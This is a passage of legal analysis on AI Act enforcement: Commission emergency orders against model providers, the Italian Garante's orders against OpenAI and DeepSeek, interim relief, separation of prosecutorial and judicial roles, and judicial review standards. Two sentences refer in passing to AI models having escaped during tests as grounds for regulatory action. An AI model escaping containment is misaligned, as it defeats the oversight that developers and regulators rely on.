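CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a submission from a technology trade association, complained that the draft of Article 5(3) lacked these rights. But Article 94 applies to providers of general-purpose models without exception, and an implementing regulation cannot remove rights that the AI Act grants. A developer under an emergency order should therefore get a hearing afterward, even though Article 5(3) doesn't mention one.

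That hearing would still have no fixed date. "As soon as possible" could mean three days or three months, and unlike the American mining law, Article 18 does not make the order expire if the authority is slow.

### Can the Commission give itself this power?

The Commission wrote Article 5(3) itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, passed the AI Act and left the Commission to adopt detailed rules for applying it. The argument that the Commission went too far runs as follows:

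1. Under Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an implementing act may set out how to apply a law. It may not add new powers to the law.
2. The Commission based its regulation on two provisions of the AI Act. Article 92(6) covers arrangements for evaluating models, and Article 101(6) covers arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine.
3. An order keeping a model off the market is not an arrangement for an evaluation. It isn't part of proceedings either, because the Commission must make it before they open.
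4. No other provision of the AI Act allows the Commission to order interim measures against a model.
5. Article 5(3) therefore has no legal basis, and a court should refuse to apply it.

CCIA Europe made this argument more briefly, writing that existing law grants such powers only over AI systems, not models, and asked the Commission to delete the article.

A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, helps the association's case. It gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over the AI systems it supervises, expressly applies Article 18's safeguards, and requires the AI Office to notify the national authority before banning a system from that country's market. Parliament and the Council set these rules for systems in the same month that the Commission adopted Article 5(3), but added nothing similar for models.

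Defenders of Article 5(3) would dispute the fourth premise. Article 93 already covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, so on this view the regulation only describes how the Commission may use an existing power in urgent cases. Legislators must also have expected urgent measures against models, because Article 94 of the AI Act imports a rule on what to do when there is no time for a hearing.

Emergency orders have a precedent in European competition law. In 1980 Camera Care, a British retailer, complained that the camera maker Hasselblad had cut off its supplies. The European Commission thought it had no power to order interim measures, since the competition rules of the time didn't mention any. The Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that the power to end an infringement would be of little use if the damage were done before the Commission could decide.

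The precedent has limits. The Court required the Commission to respect the firm's right to a hearing. Four years later, in a case about Ford's refusal to supply right-hand-drive cars to German dealers, the Court annulled an interim order because the Commission could not have ordered the same thing in its final decision. The proceedings that follow an Article 5(3) order can end in a fine, which does not take a model off the market.

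Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures. A provider that ignored an order based on Article 5(3) alone could be fined for the original breach, but perhaps not for ignoring the order.

Article 5(3) is easiest to defend as a fast version of an Article 93 request, with the same hearing rights. If the Commission claims a separate power to issue binding bans, its critics have the better argument. A developer challenging an order can raise this objection, because Article 277 of the Treaty lets a firm argue in its own case that the underlying regulation is unlawful.

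By early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether the Commission was entitled to create this power, and few commentators had taken a side. Uuk strongly supported the power, citing the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is certain. That is a reason for having the power, but it doesn't show that the Commission was entitled to create it. A note by the law firm CMS described the power without judging its legality. A Norwegian ministry, whose assessment appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), called the regulation acceptable and concluded that it adds procedure to the AI Act without changing its substantive duties, but did not specifically discuss the legal basis of Article 5(3). CCIA Europe represents large technology companies with an obvious interest in the answer, but that doesn't affect whether its legal argument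 is correct.

### Two Italian orders

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has already used emergency powers under the GDPR against AI developers.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It alleged that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an internal rule for cases too urgent to convene the board. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days.

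OpenAI had no hearing before the Garante issued its order. It blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then met the Garante by video on 5 April, six days after the order. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the restriction, which included clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. OpenAI made enough changes to restore ChatGPT on 28 April, four weeks after blocking it. The inquiry continued and led to a €15 million fine in 2024.

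The prompt hearing worked well here, but the claim of urgency was weaker. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and beyond citing the exposure of children, the order barely explained why the Garante could not have given OpenAI ten days to reply.

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where the data came from, and whether it stored the data in China. It gave DeepSeek 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante received the answer on 30 January, called it completely insufficient and restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data the same day.

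DeepSeek had a chance to answer questions before the order, but not to respond to a proposed ban. The Garante had a stronger case for acting urgently than in 2023, because a company that denies being subject to the law is unlikely to fix a problem voluntarily. But the order had no end date, and DeepSeek did not negotiate an end to it within weeks, as OpenAI had. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores the day before the order.

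The GDPR limits emergency measures to three months when a national authority takes them without the usual cooperation with other countries' regulators. That limit didn't protect either firm, because neither had an EU headquarters whose national regulator would normally have led the case.

Both firms could have gone to an Italian court. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to accept the Garante's conditions instead, since a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than four weeks. A firm under an emergency ban loses customers while it negotiates, so an authority may get concessions that a judge would not have ordered.

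### Asking the EU courts to suspend a measure

A developer that receives an emergency order from the Commission would go to the General Court in Luxembourg. Suing does not stop the order from applying. The firm must file a case asking the Court to annul the order, and separately ask the Court's president to suspend it until the judges decide. The president can grant a suspension if the firm shows three things:

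- It has a plausible argument that the order is unlawful.
- It will suffer serious and irreparable harm if it has to wait for the judgment.
- Its interest in a suspension outweighs the public's interest in applying the order immediately.

The president can suspend an order before hearing the Commission. In 2001, the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on German medicine sales, to let its competitors license its system for dividing the country into sales areas. The president provisionally suspended the order within days of the application, before hearing the Commission, and confirmed the suspension that October. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003.

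Developers would find the second condition hardest to meet. The courts usually regard lost revenue as repairable, because a firm can claim damages later. The exceptions are losses that threaten the firm's survival or permanently change its place in the market. A small European developer with one product might be able to show such a loss, but Google could hardly argue that losing European sales of one model would bankrupt it.

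A court may refuse to suspend a legal duty even when complying with it risks irreparable harm. In 2023 Amazon asked the EU courts to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish details of the advertisements on its site, arguing that publication would permanently expose confidential information. The General Court's president suspended the duty that September. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon risked serious and irreparable harm, but reversed the suspension because it could delay the law's goals for years.

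In 1999 the president of the EU's Court of First Instance refused to suspend an EU ban on using an antibiotic, made only by Pfizer, in animal feed. He gave public health priority over the company's losses. A court would probably take a similar approach to a developer accused of releasing a model that helps hackers.

Suspension may be more useful against a demand for access. According to PPC Land, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the draft AI regulation gave providers no way to contest the terms of access before complying. A developer that must hand over its weights could ask the president to suspend the demand, arguing, as Amazon did, that no later judgment would make the information secret again.

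### When a model cannot be recalled

The case for acting before a hearing depends on how a developer releases its model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because customers used them over the internet. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep a copy, and an order to withdraw the model applies only to the developer. CCIA Europe made this point when it warned that interim measures could be unworkable for open-source models.

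The best time for an emergency order is before a developer publishes a model's weights. Ordinary notice is also riskiest then, because a developer with ten working days' warning could publish on the ninth. A narrow order forbidding publication for 30 days would be enough in such a case, and the Commission could hear the developer during that time. The order would delay the release without interrupting the firm's existing business.

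When a model is already on sale, both sides can cite the effects on businesses that use it. Uuk argued that a model's failures can spread quickly to everyone who builds on it. CCIA Europe replied, in effect, that a ban spreads in the same way, because each of those businesses loses its product.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Corvane, the imaginary developer, earns €2 million a day from its model in Europe, and that a hearing takes 14 days. The Commission thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will contribute to a €5 billion cyberattack during those 14 days, and a 40% chance that a hearing would clear the firm. Banning the model before the hearing avoids an expected €50 million of damage. If the hearing then finishes in 14 days, the expected cost of a wrongful ban is about €11 million in lost revenue. If it takes 180 days, that cost rises to €144 million, but the expected benefit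 is still €50 million, because a hearing held before the ban would have ended after 14 days.

The need to act quickly justifies an emergency order before a hearing only if the hearing follows quickly. Article 5(3) does not guarantee a quick hearing, but it doesn't prevent the Commission from putting an end date and a hearing date in every order. An order with neither would be harder to defend in court as a proportionate response to an emergency.

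## Whether one body may write the rules, investigate and decide

If the European Commission uses Article 5(3) against a developer, its officials will have written the provision, investigated the model and judged the evidence. Many legal systems try to avoid this by giving rule-writing, investigation and judgment to different people or bodies, an approach called separation of functions.

The strictest arrangement uses separate bodies. Under California's AI safety law, the legislature writes the rules, the attorney general sues and a court decides. A looser arrangement divides the work among separate staff within one authority, as the French data-protection authority does. The European Commission does all three jobs itself and relies on a court with full powers to correct its mistakes afterwards.

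### What the Commission combines under the AI Act

Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act's main duties, but the Commission decides much of what they mean in practice, for example by publishing guidelines on which models the Act covers. PPC Land reports that the July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in training as a threshold for a general-purpose model.

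A higher threshold, 10²⁵ operations, triggers the extra duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission updates this threshold as technology changes, according to *Article 51*, a page on its AI Act help desk. The Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in the stricter category if it finds the model equally capable.

The Commission also has a role in codes of practice. In the 2024 text of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* reproduces, the AI Office and a board of national representatives assess whether a code covers the Act's duties. That text also let the Commission approve a code, making it valid across the EU.

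The Commission then runs the cases. It demands documents, tests models and chooses the outside experts who help. Before appointing an expert, it must look for ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This check covers the expert's independence from developers but not from the Commission, which may later rely on the expert's report to accuse the firm. The Commission also considers the firm's reply and sets the fine. Under Article 101, it informs the board of national representatives about fines "as appropriate" but doesn't have to consult it first.

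Other institutions can limit some of the Commission's power. Parliament or the Council can at any time revoke its power to change the thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI*, although changes already in force stay in force. A committee of member states gave an opinion on the Commission's procedural regulation before it was final. The Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*.

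Suppose Corvane, the imaginary developer, trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the higher threshold. The Commission decides that the model is as capable as those above it and applies the extra duties. The Commission's guidance describes a good risk assessment, its expert finds Corvane's inadequate, and its commissioners impose a fine. Corvane thinks the extra duties never applied to it, but unless it goes to court, it can only argue this to the Commission.

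### The argument for dividing the work

People who have built a case tend to read new evidence as support for it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In the 1980s the German legal scholar Bernd Schünemann ran simulated trials in which criminal judges convicted more often if they had read the prosecution's file beforehand. An official who has spent two years investigating Corvane is at greater risk of this bias than those judges, having helped write the file.

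The institution's own interests can also bias its decisions. Dropping a case after two years looks like wasted effort, and an authority that wrote unclear guidelines has an interest in finding them clear. In a 2004 article on EU competition law, Wouter Wils, a Commission official, discussed this kind of bias, including the wish to justify past work and to show a high level of enforcement.

A personal financial stake in the outcome would be worse than combining these roles in one body. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction by a village mayor who received extra pay only when he convicted. European Commission officials get no such bonus, and EU competition fines go into the EU's general budget.

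Proceedings must also look fair. In 1924 English judges quashed a motorist's conviction because the magistrates' clerk, who was with them while they considered their verdict, worked for a law firm that was acting against the motorist over the same accident. The magistrates hadn't asked the clerk for advice, but the judges decided that the public could reasonably suspect they had.

If these premises are right, a separate decision-maker would punish fewer innocent firms, and guilty firms would have less reason to call the result unfair. But the premises don't show how large the bias is. Schünemann tested individual judges, whereas a Commission fine passes through lawyers, several departments and the commissioners.

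Separating these roles also can't remove every bias. Once a model has escaped from a test, the risk looks more obvious than it did beforehand. An independent judge would know about the escape too, and would be just as likely to think the developer should have seen it coming.

### The argument for keeping it together

Expertise is the usual reason for combining the functions. Few people can judge whether an evaluation of an advanced model was sound, and the AI Office's team is small. A separate tribunal would compete with the Office for the same specialists. Officials who wrote the guidelines also know what they meant, and can apply them to 30 developers more consistently than 30 judges could.

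Speed is a less convincing reason to let one body do all three jobs. The Commission did every job itself in its first case to end in a fine under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X. The case still took almost two years, from December 2023 to December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Gathering evidence takes time whoever decides the case, and a separate decision-maker who received a finished file would probably add months rather than years.

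The defence of combining these roles therefore depends mostly on later court review. If a court can reconsider everything, the Commission's decision is more like a prosecutor's charge than a verdict, and its bias matters less. However, a firm that settles never reaches a court, and one that sues may wait years. Qualcomm waited four years for the General Court to annul its competition fine.

Combining the functions in one body can also help a guilty developer. The Commission encouraged the largest AI companies to sign its code of practice, so a finding that a signatory had ignored serious risks would embarrass the Commission as well as the company. An outside prosecutor with no part in the code would have less reason to be lenient with its signatories.

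### Why European courts accept the combination

The leading case is Menarini v. Italy, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2011. Italy's competition authority had fined Menarini, a drug company, €6 million for fixing prices and dividing up the market for diabetes tests. Menarini complained that no independent court had properly decided its case.

The Court treated the fine as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, because it was meant to punish and deter. That entitled Menarini to an independent court, but an administrative authority could make the first decision if a court could later re-examine the facts and the law and change the decision in every respect. By six votes to one, the judges found that the Italian courts had provided such a review.

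In Dubus v. France (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where one body had brought and decided a case and the later review was too narrow. The French Banking Commission opened a case against Dubus, an investment firm, drew up the charges and then reprimanded it. French law treated the Commission as a court when it punished firms, so the only appeal was on points of law. The European Court held that Dubus could reasonably believe that the same people had prosecuted and judged it. The following year France replaced the Commission with an authority that had a separate sanctions committee.

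In Grande Stevens v. Italy (2014), Italy's stock-market regulator, Consob, had imposed fines of up to €5 million over a press release about the Agnelli family's stake in Fiat. The European Court of Human Rights found that Consob was not impartial, partly because its investigators and decision-makers answered to the same president. A full review with a public hearing at the Turin Court of Appeal could have made up for this, but that court heard the case in private. Italy's highest court held a public hearing but could not reconsider the facts.

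These judgments bind countries rather than the EU, which has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. But the EU Charter gives its equivalent rights the same meaning. In 2013 the EU Court of Justice relied on Menarini to reject an argument by Schindler, a lift manufacturer, that the Commission could not lawfully both investigate a cartel and fine its members.

The same reasoning would cover a fine under the AI Act. The General Court can examine the facts and the law, change the amount, and hold a public hearing if a party asks for one. Its judges are the first independent people to decide the case, so the arrangement depends on how thoroughly they review it.

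The argument fits bans less well than fines, because the Court's unlimited jurisdiction does not extend to bans. The Commission could answer, probably correctly, that a ban prevents harm rather than punishing anyone, so the strict standard in Menarini does not apply.

### X's challenge to its fine

X's lawsuit is the first challenge to a fine under the Digital Services Act, a law whose procedure closely resembles the one for AI. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it thought blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were authentic. X, its owner Elon Musk and X.AI Holdings asked the General Court to annul the decision. X.AI Holdings is the parent company Musk formed when xAI, his AI developer, bought X in 2025.

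X.AI Holdings makes eight arguments, which EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) sets out:

- Three dispute that X.AI Holdings is responsible for X's conduct at all. They attack the Commission's theory that Musk and his companies form a single economic entity.
- One alleges unfair procedure. It argues that the Commission did not lawfully notify the company of its objections, relied on evidence it had not disclosed, and refused full access to the file.
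- Three argue that the Commission interpreted the law too broadly on deceptive design, advertising archives and researchers' access to data.
- One attacks the fine, partly because it ignores how new the rules were and covers a period before X.AI Holdings existed.

None of the eight objects to the Commission being both investigator and judge. ADF International, an advocacy group that backs X, describes the lawsuit more broadly in its press release *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), as a challenge to the Commission's role as "regulator, prosecutor, and judge". X itself alleges "prosecutorial bias" in its statement, but infers it from procedural mistakes.

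ADF International also quotes Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, who told X "You can run but you can't hide" after it left a voluntary code on disinformation in 2023. The remark could support an accusation of hostility towards X, but it was about disinformation, not checkmarks, and Breton left the Commission more than a year before the fine.

A general challenge to the Commission's combined role would probably fail, because the General Court is unlikely to depart from Schindler. The complaint about access to the file matters more for AI developers. MLex's *Details of X’s Digital Services Act appeal published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that the lawsuits also challenge the legality of the Commission's procedural rules for these cases. The AI regulation restricts access to the file in much the same way. If X won on this point, Corvane's lawyers could use the judgment against the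 AI rules.

On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join two of the cases in support of X and Musk. The main objections in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) are to the EU's reach over American companies and to holding Musk personally liable. The Commission replied the next day that it had "a solid case" and would defend it (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). As of early December, the General Court had not ruled.

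### A sanctions committee inside the regulator

France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, separates the functions within a single institution. Its chair decides whether to start sanction proceedings and appoints a rapporteur, a member of the authority who examines the case and proposes a penalty. A committee of six other members, which the chair cannot join, hears the firm and decides. The rapporteur argues the case but leaves the committee to deliberate alone. The firm can then appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

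In 2022 the committee fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million for collecting photographs of people in France without a legal basis. The case was not difficult, because Clearview had ignored an earlier order to stop, but it shows that an authority can separate its functions and still impose a large fine.

The separation is incomplete. The committee's members belong to the same 18-member CNIL as the rapporteur, and their colleagues elect them. A member who will work with the rapporteur for years may hesitate to reject the rapporteur's proposal.

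France's Constitutional Council requires some separation of roles within a regulator. In 2013 it struck down the telecoms regulator's power to impose penalties because the law did not adequately separate prosecution and investigation from judgment. The government restored the power by ordinance the next year and separated the roles.

The Commission couldn't easily copy the French committee, because the EU treaties make commissioners collectively responsible for the Commission's decisions. It could still ask a panel of officials who had not worked on a case to look for weaknesses in it. The Commission introduced such panels in competition law after EU judges annulled three of its merger bans in 2002. The AI regulation does not require them, but the Commission could set them up without changing any law.

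### How far American law separates the functions

The US Constitution demands less separation than France does. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Wisconsin's medical board to hold a hearing on suspending the licence of Duane Larkin, a doctor the board itself had investigated. The Court presumed that officials were honest and required Larkin to show a serious risk that they had prejudged the case. It pointed out that judges routinely approve arrest warrants and then preside over the trials.

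Whether combining these roles violates due process can depend on what an individual official did in the case. In Williams v. Pennsylvania (2016), the state's chief justice had voted to reinstate a death sentence that he had authorised prosecutors to seek almost 30 years earlier, when he was district attorney. The Supreme Court held that he should not have taken part. A developer would therefore have a stronger complaint if the same official approved the investigation and decided the case than if different officials at the same agency did.

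When a law requires a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 bars agency staff who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it or advising those who do. An administrative law judge, an agency employee with some protection from dismissal, normally hears the evidence and writes the first decision.

The separation between investigating and deciding does not apply to the agency's leaders. The commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission can vote to accuse a company and later decide its appeal from the administrative law judge. The separation also does not cover most export-control decisions, because Congress exempted them from this part of the Act. Commerce officials could therefore decide in June 2026 that Anthropic's models were dangerous and order the company to restrict them without involving an administrative judge. Export penalties do require a formal hearing.

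Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, objected to the FTC's combined role after the agency challenged its purchase of a rival. In Axon v. FTC (2023), the Supreme Court allowed the company to take its constitutional complaints directly to a federal court. The justices reasoned that if the FTC's procedure was unlawful, court review afterward would come too late. They did not decide whether the procedure was lawful. The FTC dropped the case that October, so Axon never got a ruling on that question.

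### Do agencies win more often before their own judges?

Axon told the courts that the FTC had not lost an in-house case in 25 years. Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, said in 2015 that in nearly two decades of competition cases, the commissioners had upheld every administrative law judge's ruling for the agency's staff and reversed every ruling against them.

Some of this pattern is to be expected, because commissioners vote to bring a case only if they think the company has probably broken the law, and there were few cases. A better test is whether outside judges agree with the commissioners' decisions. In a 2013 study, Wright and Angela Diveley found that appeal courts reversed the FTC's competition decisions more often than those of ordinary federal judges. They described their evidence as preliminary, but it counts against the argument from expertise.

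The case of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, shows how long it can take to correct the FTC. In 2013 the agency accused LabMD of poor data security, using the same power over unfair practices that it could use against an AI developer. An administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015, and the commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out their order because it was too vague to enforce. By then LabMD had been out of business for about four years.

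There is better evidence about the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2015 that the SEC had won 90% of its contested in-house cases since October 2010, compared with 69% in federal court. A retired SEC judge told the newspaper about pressure to favour the agency. The SEC's inspector general investigated and found nothing to substantiate the allegation of bias, according to Burr & Forman's *SEC OIG Cannot Substantiate ALJ Bias*.

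Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, collected the SEC's enforcement actions against 10,967 defendants from fiscal years 2007 to 2015. The SEC won 90% of the cases that its own judges decided and 88% of those that federal judges decided. A newspaper had reported a larger gap, but it left out summary judgments, in which a judge rules without a trial. Most of the SEC's decided cases end that way.

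The mix of cases also affected the SEC's win rates. The SEC finds insider trading and accounting fraud harder to prove wherever it sues, and it usually takes those cases to court. Suppose the SEC would win 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones before any judge. If it takes 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones to its own judges, it wins 87 of 100. If it takes 50 of each to court, it wins 75. The in-house judges look biased even though both sets of judges would decide any given case the same way.

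By then, half of the comment letters on the SEC's proposed changes to its in-house procedure had cited the newspaper's figures, according to Velikonja, and two bills in Congress had relied on them.

Velikonja left open the possibility that the choice of judge makes a difference. The SEC could choose where to bring most cases, and *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage* explains why this makes a clean comparison difficult. An agency that sent its weaker cases to friendly judges could have the same win rate in both places. Reading the decisions avoids part of this problem. Zaring, in *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, read five years of in-house opinions and judged them unbiased. The SEC evidence therefore gives little support to claims of bias, but it cannot rule bias out.

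### Fines that need a jury

The Supreme Court has still restricted the fines that agencies can impose in-house. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the SEC had fined a hedge-fund manager $300,000 for fraud through its own proceedings. The Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in many civil cases, entitled him to a jury trial. It relied mainly on the penalty being meant to punish, but also noted that the charge resembled fraud claims that courts have long heard.

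In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling put more than 200 laws in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The Court kept an exception for "public rights", which historically include immigration, tax collection and foreign commerce.

The Court has applied this exception to some modern safety rules. If a federal AI regulator fined a developer for lying to customers about a model's safety, the fine would closely resemble the one in Jarkesy, so a jury would probably have to decide the case. A fine for failing to file a risk assessment has no obvious equivalent in older law, so the government could argue that no jury was needed. The argument for the exception is strongest for export control penalties, because they concern foreign commerce.

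The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four mobile-phone carriers over their handling of customers' location data, including $57 million for AT&T. AT&T paid, then argued that Jarkesy entitled it to a jury. On 4 June 2026 the Court ruled against AT&T by eight votes to one.

The Court reasoned that nobody has to pay an FCC fine until a jury has agreed with it. A carrier that refuses to pay owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it in other matters. To collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case from the beginning, without deference to the FCC. The carriers argued that no company wants to defy its main regulator while it waits for a lawsuit that may never come. Chief Justice John Roberts compared their choice to that of criminal defendants, who often give up a trial by pleading guilty.

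Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have returned the carriers' money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay. Other companies now know they don't have to pay.

Congress could use this model for the AI regulator that three pending bills would create. The agency could investigate and propose a fine, and the developer could pay or wait for a trial. The European Commission's fines under the AI Act would fail the American test, because suing does not suspend a firm's duty to pay. In competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment until the judgment, but the guarantee also costs money.

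### Leaving the case to an attorney general

American states avoid the problem by having their lawyers seek penalties in court. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which a court can set at up to $1 million per violation. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of who the law covers, but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

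New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but the attorney general must go to court to penalise a developer for breaking the safety rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Penalty | Who writes the detailed rules | Who brings the case | Who decides first | Must the firm pay before a court rules? |
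|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act fine on a model provider | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Yes, unless it gets a suspension or gives a guarantee |
| French data-protection fine | EU and French legislators, with CNIL guidance | The CNIL's chair and rapporteur | The CNIL's sanctions committee | Yes, unless a court suspends the fine |
| FCC fine | The FCC | The FCC | The FCC, then a jury if the firm refuses to pay | No |
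| California SB 53 penalty | The legislature | The attorney general | A court | No |

The Commission combines the most functions of any of these authorities, yet it can also impose by far the largest fine. Its maximum fine for Alphabet, three percent of turnover, would be thousands of times California's maximum for one violation. If the risk of wrongful punishment were the only concern, the Commission would need an independent decision-maker more than California does.

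But dividing the work gives more people the power to stop a deserved penalty. If the FCC finds a serious breach and the company refuses to pay, the Justice Department may decide to use its lawyers on other cases. In California, if the attorney general declines to sue a developer that hid a safety incident, nobody else can seek the penalty. A judge can protect a developer from a weak case, but judges can't bring cases themselves.

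## How closely courts examine a regulator's decision

European human rights law lets one authority both accuse a firm and judge it because a court can correct the decision afterwards. How much that protects the firm depends on the standard of review, the rule for how closely the court examines the decision. The court may accept any decision that isn't obviously wrong, or it may hear the whole case again.

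### Four standards applied to one fine

Suppose a law forbids releasing a model that gives hackers "serious help", and a regulator fines Corvane, the imaginary developer, €50 million for breaking it. The regulator's expert gave the model 20 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 14 of the 20 tasks by that count, or 70%. Corvane replies that only 50 of the 200 attempts succeeded, or 25%. It also argues that "serious help" must mean more help than a hacker could get from a search engine, and that the expert never made that comparison.

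The loosest standard is manifest error, which EU courts have traditionally applied to complex economic and technical assessments. The judges ask only whether the regulator made an obvious mistake. Real hackers try more than once, so counting the best of ten attempts is at least defensible. Corvane therefore loses under this standard, but it would win if the expert had tested the wrong model.

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the main American test, the regulator must have examined the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision. The judges will ask why the regulator ignored the 150 failed attempts and whether it answered the point about search engines, but they won't choose between 70% and 25%. If the regulator said nothing about either issue, they will set the fine aside, but the regulator can write a better explanation and impose the same fine again.

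When judges exercise independent judgment on the law, they decide for themselves what "serious help" means, however reasonable the regulator's reading was. If they agree with Corvane, the regulator loses, because its expert measured the wrong thing. This strict standard covers only legal questions, and judges normally apply a looser test to the facts.

In a full rehearing, the judges decide everything again. They can question the expert, look at new tests and set their own fine. They might find the model no better than a search engine and cancel the fine, or find it more dangerous than the regulator thought.

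The ranking is rough because judges apply the first two tests more strictly in some cases than in others, and EU judges now check more than the words "manifest error" suggest.

### What EU judges must check

A developer that wants to overturn a Commission decision sues under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The General Court reviews whether the decision was lawful. It can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, got the law or the facts wrong, or misused its powers. The court can't rewrite the decision itself, so the Commission has to do that in line with the judgment.

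Judges decide legal questions for themselves. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over models that escaped during tests, for example, the General Court will decide whether the AI Act's research exemption covers those models. Judges have deferred more to the Commission on technical assessments. *Understanding Limits of Judicial Review* (2014), on EU competition law, gives the traditional reason: some questions of fact have no right or wrong answer, and where there is room for choice, the Commission should make it.

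In 2011 the Court of Justice limited that deference. The Commission had fined several copper tube makers, including the KME group and the Greek company Chalkor, for running cartels. The General Court cut Chalkor's fine from €9.16 million to €8.25 million because the company had joined only one of the cartel's three branches, but it left KME's fines unchanged. Both companies appealed, arguing that the General Court had deferred too much to the Commission to give them a real review.

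According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgments in Cases C-272/09 P KME Germany AG and Others* (2011), judges can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip an in-depth review of the law and the facts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Chalkor AE Epexergasias Metallon v European Commission* (2011) lists what they must check:

- whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent
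- whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation
- whether it supports the conclusions that the Commission drew from it

These checks would help Corvane. A judge doesn't need to understand hacking to see that solving 14 of 20 tasks can't prove the model beats a search engine if nobody tested a search engine.

But the firm must identify each error and provide evidence of it, with a few exceptions, such as when a decision gives no reasons. Judges don't look for errors themselves, so if Corvane's lawyers overlook the best-of-ten counting, the judges probably will too.

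KME and Chalkor also lost their appeals. The Court of Justice concluded that the General Court had carried out a full review, despite its repeated references to the Commission's wide discretion. A sceptic could say the ruling changed how judges describe their reviews more than how they conduct them.

The checks may also offer less protection when the EU restricts a product to protect health or safety. In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld the ban on Pfizer's animal-feed antibiotic, even though the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to human health. The judges said they couldn't replace the institutions' scientific assessment with their own. The institutions could depart from the committee's advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Commission would surely cite that judgment if a developer challenged an order to withdraw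 a model.

### How the Court can reset a fine

EU judges can review more than the lawfulness of a fine, because Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives them unlimited jurisdiction over fines. Article 261 of the Treaty allows legislation to grant this jurisdiction over penalties.

The maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a fine of up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. It is 5% for a developer with a turnover of €300 million, and a start-up with annual sales of €20 million could in theory be fined nine months of sales. Article 99, which covers most other breaches, applies the lower of its two limits to small firms. Article 101 has no such rule,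 so a start-up would have to rely on the Commission, or the Court, to keep the fine proportionate.

Suppose the Commission fines the first developer €400 million and the second €12 million. The Court could cancel either fine. It could also cut the €400 million to €250 million because the breach lasted only a few weeks, or raise the €12 million to €15 million because the firm had hidden evidence. It presumably couldn't exceed the maximum fine. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court (Second Chamber)* (2025) explains that judges using this power don't have to follow the Commission's guidelines on fines and can consider information that emerged after the decision. Their figure then replaces the Commission's as if it had been the original fine.

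Increases in fines are rare. In 2007 the General Court raised the chemical company BASF's €35 million fine for a cartel in an animal-feed vitamin, but only by about €54,000.

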